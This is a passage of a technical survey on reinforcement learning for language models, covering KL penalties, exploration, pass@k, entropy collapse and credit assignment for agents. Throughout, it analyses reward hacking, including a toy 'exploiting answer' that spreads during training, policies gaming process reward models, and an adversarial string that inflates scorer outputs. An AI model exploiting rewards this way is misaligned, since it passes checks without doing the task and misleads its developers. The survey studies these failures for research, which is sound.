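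Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, proved the results for the loss and found such penalties in several open-source projects. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave a similar reward at each KL divergence. Near the reference model, the two directions of KL are almost equal. The two methods differed when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL alone. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

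The direction of the KL also matters for reward hacking. In the three-answer example at β = 1, using k3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL optimum, where the exploiting answer has a probability of 56% instead of 8%.

With answers of many tokens, k2 in the loss is correct for each token's own divergence but ignores how a token affects the divergence of later ones. The two versions multiply each token's ∇log π by different amounts:

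whole answer: k1_t + k1_{t+1} + … + k1_T

token by token: k1_t

Tang and Munos reduced KL faster with the whole-answer version. *EMA Policy Gradient* nevertheless recommends the token-by-token version for reasoning models and agents, because their answers are long and their rewards are reliable. It also multiplies k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient, which makes both the value and the token-level gradient correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a similar option in the training library verl that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

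### The four combinations in experiments

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, with either the k1 or the k3 estimator placed in either the reward or the loss. The experiments used RLOO advantages, five answers per prompt, and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Of the four combinations, only k1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient.

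| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β tested except 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05, where the model performed about as well as with no penalty, but unstable at 1. A larger β amplifies the gradient noise without keeping the policy any closer to the reference model.

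Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its accuracy was 6.2% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences. Shah and colleagues also put the estimators in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. For Qwen at β = 0.1, all three unbiased versions did better than k3 in the loss.

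They conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. The experiment supports this, but the same β can give a different penalty strength in the two versions. A smaller β gave higher accuracy with both, and k3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model in forward KL. Part of the disadvantage of k3 in the loss may therefore come from a stronger penalty. Comparing the two versions at equal KL would separate this effect from that of the biased gradient.

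The results also do not show that a penalty is needed. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training on the number puzzle Countdown, with samples up to 20 updates old. Runs without it became unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both at β = 0.005, kept training stable.

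*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found related problems in models that fill in many tokens of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the KL estimate fell far below zero. Using k3 caused sudden spikes in the gradient, while k2 stayed stable. The spikes occur because k3's gradient contains u, which has no upper limit. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.01%, u is 1,000.

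### Choosing β

For tasks with checkable answers, developers who keep the penalty usually make it small. DeepSeek-AI used β = 0.001 for R1-Zero. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), adding a penalty of 0.001 to GRPO preserved the model's accuracy, while a penalty of 0.1 lowered it by more than five percentage points.

These numbers transfer poorly between systems that scale their rewards differently, and in GRPO the penalty's strength even varies between prompts. The algorithm divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged, so the average update for a prompt that the model solves with probability q is roughly

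∇q/σ − β · ∇KL = (1/σ) · ( ∇q − βσ · ∇KL )

The effective weight is βσ, which is 0.5β for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.1β for one it solves 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore weaker on problems the model almost never solves, where a passing answer is more likely to be an exploit. But when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, a penalty in the loss still moves the policy back toward the reference model.

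An *adaptive* β adjusts to the scale of the rewards. The developer chooses a target KL divergence, and the program raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when below. A typical rule changes β by at most 2% per update so that one noisy measurement has little effect. Doubling all the rewards would then raise β instead of moving the policy further from the reference model.

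β can also follow a fixed schedule. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries with β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Accuracy was 2.09% higher than with no penalty at all. The policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 instead of 0.10, so its answers stayed more varied.

### Resetting the reference model

In a long training run, a fixed reference model increasingly constrains the policy. DeepSeek-AI therefore replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, about 25 times, which returned the KL penalty to zero each time.

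Resets also remove the limit on the total distance. If training reaches the optimal policy π* before each reset, every phase multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After n phases, the result is the same as a single phase with a penalty of β/n. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the exploiting answer has a probability of 8% after the first phase, 42% after the second and 98% after the fourth. β stays the same in every phase, so a developer who looked only at β would not notice that the overall penalty had weakened.

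*EMA Policy Gradient* replaces sudden resets with a reference model that follows the policy gradually. After each update, the reference's weights become η times their old values plus 1 − η times the policy's. With this change and a more precise KL estimate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% accuracy on olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. That comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. The reference can also drift arbitrarily far over a long run.

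### Training without the penalty

Many RLVR recipes set β to zero. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO's developers did so to let the model explore further and to save memory. A frozen 7-billion-parameter reference model takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight, and it has to process every sampled answer. The usual argument for the penalty is also weaker when a program checks the answers, because a program doesn't become less accurate on unfamiliar text the way a reward model does, although it can still have loopholes.

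*AGPO* (2026) measured the cost of a small penalty on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a variant of GRPO that puts more weight on wrong answers.

| β | MATH, one attempt | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, best of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 30.1% | 76.8% |
| 0.0005 | 76.8% | 29.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.001 | 76.3% | 28.5% | 76.6% |

The differences are small, and the paper warns that performance declined noticeably when training without a penalty continued for hundreds of steps.

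Some evidence for the KL penalty to a reference model concerns a different penalty, which measures distance from the policy that generated the batch. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards when the penalty coefficient β was zero, but the models started from random weights and had no reference model. The result is therefore about the risks of reusing samples, which PPO's clipping also addresses.

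Dymetman points out that without a penalty, the objective no longer refers to the starting model, which leaves room for forgetting. Yet models trained with reinforcement learning often forget little. Lambert describes *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which argues that on-policy training tends to find a policy that solves the new task and is close to the original in KL. The loss of earlier abilities correlated strongly with the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts (R² = 0.96). The use of on-policy data accounted for the whole difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and training on wrong answers had no discernible effect. The proposed reason is that a policy samples answers that are already fairly likely under it, so each update starts from nearby behaviour.

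This is good evidence that on-policy training forgets less than fine-tuning on answers from another source, but weaker evidence that a penalty is unnecessary. A preference for nearby solutions doesn't limit how far the policy moves when a more distant policy gets more reward. In the three-answer example without a penalty, the KL divergence rises from about 0.3 nats toward 4.6 as the policy shifts to the exploiting answer, even though every sample is on-policy.

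Developers can also directly protect abilities the model had before reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that OpenAI added next-token training on pretraining text to InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to reverse drops in performance on standard language benchmarks.

### Comparing KL figures between papers

Two papers can report very different KL divergences for the same model. To make the figures comparable, researchers need to record:

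- The units. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits.
- The direction, written as a formula. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) "reverse", while most papers call it "forward". *RL's Razor* measures from the original model to the trained one, the opposite of the usual penalty.
- Whether the figure is a sum or a mean over tokens. A mean of 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens is a sum of 10 nats.
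- The estimator, the prompts, and the reference model, including any resets.
- The sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier.

The effect of temperature on the KL estimate is easy to overlook. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy in the two-token example writes A 94% of the time instead of 80%, and the divergence rises from 0.19 to 0.47 nats if the program applies that temperature to both models. If the program samples at 0.5 but records probabilities at 1, the average of k1 is 0.39, which is not the KL divergence at either temperature. The same problem affects k3. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens come from the distribution whose probabilities the program uses.

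## Exploration: which behaviours training can find

A KL penalty affects how far training moves the policy, but training can only move the policy toward answers that the policy samples. *Exploration* means trying actions whose value is unknown. In games and robotics, a policy often starts from random weights, so at first it acts more or less at random. When rewards are rare, developers may add a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One classical bonus rewards the policy for outcomes that a second network predicts badly, and *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this bonus as a template.

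A language model explores by sampling from the probabilities it learned in pretraining, which already favour sensible text. Choosing tokens at random would be useless, because almost no random string of tokens makes sense. By sampling from the learned probabilities, training can find long, correct solutions, but this also ties the search to text that is likely under the starting model.

### Coverage, pass@k and entropy

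A model's *coverage* of a task is the total probability it gives to successful answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over a set of problems. To estimate it for one problem, they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k samples would include a correct one:

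pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 256, pass@64 is 44%.

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are:

H = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer. In the three-answer example, the reference model's entropy is 0.65 nats, compared with a maximum of log 3, or 1.10. Entropy also includes variety among wrong answers, so high entropy does not guarantee good coverage.

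### The odds of sampling a rare exploit

The pass@k formula applies equally to exploits. The table gives the chance that at least one exploit appears among a number of samples.

| Probability of the exploit | 8 samples | 64 samples | 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the three-answer example) | 7.7% | 47% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

With groups of eight answers, the 1% exploit takes 13 groups on average to appear. Until then, the policy gets no reward for it, and updates that favour the honest answer make it slightly rarer. When a group does contain the exploit, along with five honest and two weak answers, one Dr. GRPO update with a learning rate of 1 raises its probability from 1% to about 1.4%. The exploit is then more likely to appear again, and once its probability reaches 10%, it appears in 57% of groups. A hack can therefore be absent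 for many steps and then spread quickly.

Training can discover an exploit that works on a single prompt only when that prompt comes up, but it can discover one that works on every prompt, such as a phrase that the reward model overrates, in any answer. If such a phrase has a 0.01% probability of appearing in each answer, it has a 99% chance of appearing at least once within 100 updates of 512 answers each.

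### What happens when the target is rare or absent

Clay and colleagues varied coverage directly. They rewarded four Qwen models for producing one particular movie quote, using two kinds of reward. The *sparse* reward was zero unless the whole quote appeared. The *dense* reward gave partial credit, with more credit when fewer single-character edits were needed to turn the answer into the quote.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
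|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of all four models on the quote, which raised its starting probability to between 8% and 43%. Training with sparse reward then brought every copy above 92%. Copies they had trained to avoid the quote started at zero and stayed there with either reward.

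A second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a single problem from the 2025 AIME that asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. For the dense reward, a judge model gave credit for five steps of the solution, with more for later steps.

| Starting model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned toward the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
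| Fine-tuned against the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dense reward helped models that already succeeded occasionally, but it never produced a success in a model that started at zero. These results support a narrower claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model. They also trained and tested on the same problem and wrote the partial credit around its known solution, so the 92% does not show that the model became better at mathematics in general. Starting probability alone does not determine the outcome, since sparse reward worked from 3.5% on the quote but stalled from 3.9% on the AIME problem.

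The model that had been fine-tuned against the AIME answer still raised its average dense reward to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues interpreted this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. An answer without the correct final number could earn no more than that, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress even though the model never solved the problem.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

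If training depends on what the model already samples, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128.

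Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but that test covered only two AIME problems. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k.

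Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the policy. In their experiments, some problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

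A model with a 0.1% success rate fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so 256 failures do not prove that a problem was out of reach. A second experiment, by Suqin Yuan and colleagues, is more persuasive. They trained only on prompts where all eight answers had failed, lowering the probability of those answers, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues had found such updates harmful, but they measured single-attempt accuracy.

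Experiments with artificial tasks can control what a model knows before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points.

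In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught models two operations on strings of digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Some models also saw examples that combined the operations. Qu then used GRPO to train all the models on combinations, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Every model in this table could already perform each operation separately.

| Model | Combined examples seen | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
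|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B could do the parts of the task, but training also required some complete solutions to reinforce. Gemma looked just as incapable, with no success in 9,600 test samples. But Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, and GRPO built on those rare successes. The same could happen with an exploit, so a search of several thousand samples before training can miss behaviour that training later makes common.

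Other studies reach different verdicts partly because they measure different things:

- Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. Sharpening appeared only when supervised fine-tuning came first. They stopped at 32 attempts, though, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed more than that to catch up.
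- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Their method first fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems per round, so the new solutions may come from the teacher.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked at the structure of solutions to the number puzzle Countdown. Trained models combined familiar subtasks in arrangements absent from training, a change that pass@k alone does not reveal.
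- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because it depends on what the starting model can do. The controlled experiments support this. Reinforcement learning can turn known skills into solutions that the base model almost never produced, but it needs a first success, or partial credit that leads to one. Whether producing such solutions counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

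### Why random rewards can improve a model

Clay and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models but not those of other model families. This seems impossible, because a reward that doesn't depend on the answer acts like a baseline and adds nothing to the average policy gradient.

Any change must therefore come from sampling noise, or from details such as clipping that make the update differ from the plain policy gradient. Clay and colleagues propose that the prompts determine how this noise changes the model. With a few prompts on one subject, training repeatedly reinforces the answers the model already tends to give. With many varied prompts, it rewards arbitrary behaviour on all of them and gradually erases what the model had learned.

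They tested this with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics benchmarks after training on 100 mathematics prompts. After training on 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely improved on one and got worse on the other.

OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong tendency toward correct mathematics, did badly in both settings. Training its fine-tuned version on 100 mathematics prompts cut accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge and instruction following changed by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, entropy jumped around step 400 and all three abilities collapsed.

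The explanation fits both models, but the two prompt sets differ in size and repetition as well as breadth, and for Qwen they also differ in subject. Suqin Yuan and colleagues found that more lenient scoring, which accepted a correct result in any marked box, raised the base model's score on every benchmark. Some early RLVR gains may therefore come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better reasoning. A higher mathematics score for a Qwen model is thus weak evidence that a new reward works unless the developers also try a random reward.

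### Entropy collapse

*Entropy collapse* is a sharp fall in policy entropy early in training, after which the policy keeps sampling nearly the same answers. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the policy-gradient update itself. If each answer has its own logit and the learning rate α is small, one update changes the entropy by about

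ΔH ≈ −α · average of [ π(y) · A(y) · (log π(y) + H) ]

The average of log π(y) is −H, so the last factor is positive for answers with above-average log-probability and negative for those below average. The table applies the formula to the first update in the three-answer example, with α = 1.

| Answer | Advantage | log π + H | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.27 | +0.30 | −0.039 |
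| Weak | −0.73 | −0.58 | −0.036 |
| Exploiting | +2.27 | −3.95 | +0.001 |

Entropy falls when training reinforces a common good answer or discourages an uncommon bad one. A pretrained model's likely answers are often its better ones, so both happen frequently. Reinforcing a rare answer raises entropy, but the effect is tiny at first because it is scaled by the answer's probability, π(y). In the run without a penalty, entropy drops from 0.65 to about 0.1 nats as the honest answer takes over, rises to about 0.7 when the exploit becomes equally likely, and then falls again.

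Making several updates on the same batch worsens the collapse. Clipping limits the change, and DAPO's higher upper limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow more. Petrenko and colleagues also found that many programs contribute to the collapse by rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing importance ratios. The rounding makes the ratios slightly too large on average, so good tokens reach the upper limit too early and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late, which lowers entropy.

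### Remedies and their measured effects

Sampling at a higher temperature does not fully restore the pass@k lost in training. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

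Stopping training earlier is simple and fairly effective. In Suqin Yuan and colleagues' runs, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, compared several remedies on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. One is an *entropy bonus*, which adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. Zhou's method checks eight answers to each prompt from the base model. If none is correct, it replaces the reward update for that prompt with a KL penalty toward the base model.

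| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 updates | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, stopped after 300 updates | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| KL penalty on all prompts, β = 0.035 | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| KL penalty only on prompts the base model failed | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Zhou repeated only the first and last rows with other random seeds, and both results held. Zhou tried only one setting for each alternative, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Zhou attributes the losses under GRPO to problems that the base model rarely solves, whose correct answers disappear before training samples them often enough. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper's counts are hard to reconcile, because it reports an average of 654 such problems lost but only 201 lost across all problems.

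Hu and colleagues add the classical novelty bonus to GRPO, giving an accepted answer more reward if its meaning differs from that of earlier answers to the same prompt. When too few answers to a prompt succeed, the method also restarts from a partial solution that the model wrote with low average entropy. For Qwen3-1.7B, average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.1% with plain GRPO to 52.0%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The bonus alone accounted for most of the gain, while restarting alone lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points. As with MARA, a rare wrong answer that the checker accepts would also get the bonus.

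## Assigning credit across tokens, turns and tool calls

Once a policy has sampled a successful answer, the training algorithm has to determine which parts to reinforce. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and an agent may call dozens of tools, before receiving a single score. *Credit assignment* is the problem of dividing that score among the earlier actions.

### One score for a whole answer

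Suppose a problem asks for the price of a 40-euro ticket after a 25% discount, plus a 2-euro fee. The model makes a mistake, notices it and still arrives at the correct total of 32. The table gives invented probabilities that the policy would reach the correct answer from each point, starting at 60% before the first step.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | True advantage | Whole-answer advantage |
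|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 40 is 10. | 70% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| The ticket costs 40 + 10 = 50. | 20% | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| A discount lowers the price, so it costs 30. | 90% | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| With the fee, that makes 32. | 100% | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The true advantages add up to 0.4, which is the final score of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.6. A method without a critic gives every token the full 0.4, so training on this sample makes the mistake more likely.

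Other samples offset this. Only 20% of answers recover after the wrong step, which gives the step a credit of +0.4, while the other 80% fail and give it −0.6. Its average credit is −0.4, which differs from the true −0.5 because the baseline is the chance of success before the first step, not before the second. That difference is the same for every possible second step, so it doesn't change the average gradient.

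Giving every token the same credit makes the updates noisier. Suppose only one token in a 1,000-token answer affects the result. The other 999 have a true advantage of zero but receive the same credit as the decisive one. Their contributions cancel over many samples, but if the tokens' gradients are similar in size and unrelated in direction, the update's variance is about 1,000 times what the decisive token alone would cause.

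KL penalties raise the same problem. Lambert notes that RLOO subtracts the answer's total penalty from its score, so one unusual token lowers the credit of all the others. PPO instead subtracts each token's penalty from that token's reward.

### Estimating the value of each step

VinePPO estimates the missing values by returning to each point and sampling new continuations. With nine continuations per point, the estimated advantage of the wrong step in the ticket example has a standard error of 0.20, so its advantage of −0.5 is usually detectable. The first step's advantage of +0.1 has a standard error of 0.22, so it is too small to detect reliably. Using 256 continuations per point reduces that error to 0.04 but requires 1,024 extra completions for this four-step answer.

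For an agent, resampling also requires restoring everything the agent has changed, such as files or a browser session. GiGPO, a method that *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes, instead looks for identical states in different runs of the same task. Suppose five runs in a web shop reach the same results page. Three open the first product, and one of them succeeds. Two refine the search, and both succeed. The average success rate from that page is 60%, so refining the search gets an advantage of +0.4 and opening the product gets −0.27. GiGPO combines this with an advantage for the whole run. The comparison needs no extra sampling, but it only works at states that more than one run reaches.

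A process reward model avoids resampling during training by scoring the steps directly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied two such models whose step scores are combined differently into a score for the whole answer. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its last score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score. If both models were accurate, the ticket answer would get a score near 1 from Skywork and near 0 from Qwen. Using the last score suits a developer who wants models to correct their own mistakes, while using the lowest suits one who needs every line of a proof to be correct.

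### When extra rewards leave the goal unchanged

Adding rewards for intermediate steps, known as *reward shaping*, can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never does. Choose any function Φ, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state. For each move from state s to state s′, add

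F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy under the new rewards is then the best under the old ones. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

For text, the first half of the theorem takes one line to check. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero after the answer ends, the extra rewards from state s_t onward add up to

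[Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] + [Φ(s_{t+2}) − Φ(s_{t+1})] + … + [0 − Φ(s_T)] = −Φ(s_t)

The return from s_t therefore becomes G_t − Φ(s_t). The subtracted term acts as an ordinary baseline, so the average gradient stays the same. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also stays the same, because the return for every answer to a given prompt is reduced by the same amount, Φ(prompt).

If Φ is the true chance of success, the shaped rewards in the ticket example are the true advantages in the table. A good potential therefore gives useful credit at every step, while a bad one slows learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn action values, shaping with Φ produces the same updates as starting the value estimates from Φ.

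Rewards outside this form can lead to unintended behavior. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in loops to collect the reward repeatedly. A potential-based reward would have subtracted as much for riding away from the goal as it added for riding toward it. Ng and colleagues trace several such failures to rewards that are not potential-based.

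Text generation cannot return to an earlier state, because each state contains its whole history. With γ = 1, the condition is then that the extra rewards must add up to the same total for every complete answer to the prompt. If the extra rewards for one answer total 0.5 more than those for another, they reverse the order of the two answers whenever the final reward favours the second by less than 0.5.

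Most process rewards fail this test. If the reward is the sum of a process reward model's scores for each step, ten steps that score 0.8 each total 8, while four steps that score 0.9 each total 3.6, so padding increases the reward. Averaging the scores removes the incentive to pad, but the total process reward still differs between answers. Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next comes closer to passing, but the program must also subtract the last score at the end. Developers often leave out that subtraction on purpose because they want sound reasoning to count in its own right, but this also makes the process reward model's mistakes part of the training goal.

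Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the existing reward, so if a checker accepts an exploit, shaping preserves the exploit too.

### How policies exploit process rewards

Tiwari and colleagues first tested how editing solutions affects the scores from the two process reward models. Rewording a solution changed the average score by at most 0.04, which is desirable. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's average score by only 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20. Inserting a baseless assumption into the reasoning lowered Qwen's average score by 0.78, but Skywork's by only 0.15.

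They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

| Process reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | From about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Never above 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With Qwen's scores, the policy ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect.

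The policy trained with Skywork's reward model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but the policy's low accuracy suggests that much of it was also undeserved.

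This was a severe test because the policy could hardly solve any problems, so it had little to gain except by exploiting the scorer. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. The experiment also gave no reward for correct final answers, though Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining such a reward with process scores. Even so, it shows that an attack-resistant scorer can fail in training. The researchers had searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack lowered Qwen's scores, yet it was Qwen's scores that GRPO drove to a perfect 1.0.

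### Which tokens count as an agent's actions

An agent's run consists of *turns*, each with one response from the model and the environment's reply. Only the tokens the policy sampled are actions. The table shows a short run with one search.

| Part of the run | Tokens | Written by | Action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and task | 300 | Developer and user | No |
| Reasoning and search request | 150 | Policy | Yes |
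| Search results | 2,000 | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning and final answer | 200 | Policy | Yes |

*Tool-output masking* multiplies the loss on the search results by zero but keeps them in the context, so the policy can still use them when it writes the answer. Without the mask, search results would make up 85% of the tokens that the update reinforces or discourages.

The mask has to apply to the rest of the algorithm too. The importance ratios, the KL penalty and the answer length T_i in GRPO should include only the policy's tokens. If a program counts the search results and divides by 2,350 tokens instead of 350, every action in this run gets less than a sixth of its proper weight. With a critic, the temporal-difference residual for the last token of the search request has to skip the results and use the predicted value after them.

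Long runs may not fit in the model's context, so developers cut old turns or replace them with a summary. The state is then whatever is in the context. *VETTA* (2026), which presents a method for training multi-turn agents, defines an agent's context as the task, the current observation and whatever earlier history is included. Training must compute each token's probability from the same context that the model had when it wrote the token. Otherwise the importance ratio compares probabilities under two different prompts, and it can be far from 1 even if the weights have not changed.

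If the policy writes the summary, the summary's tokens are actions and should receive some of the credit for later success. If a separate program writes the summary, its tokens are part of the environment and should be masked out of the policy loss. A critic that reads only the shortened context can't distinguish histories that were shortened to the same text, but its prediction is still a valid baseline.

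### Random tool results

Tools also add noise that even a perfect critic cannot remove. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success before it sends a search request. The search returns a useful page 70% of the time, which raises the chance to 90%. Otherwise it returns a useless page, which lowers the chance to 20%. The average chance after the search is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so the request has an advantage of +0.09. In any one run, though, the value changes by either +0.3 or −0.4. For text without tools, a perfect critic would give the exact advantage from a single sample.

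Group averages have this problem too, because an agent that searched sensibly and got a useless page scores lower than one that searched carelessly and got lucky. Developers can reduce the noise by storing tool replies, so that identical requests within a group get identical results. Discarding runs in which a tool crashed is riskier, because if the agent's own requests cause the crashes, training never penalizes those requests.

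### Rewards and advantages for each turn

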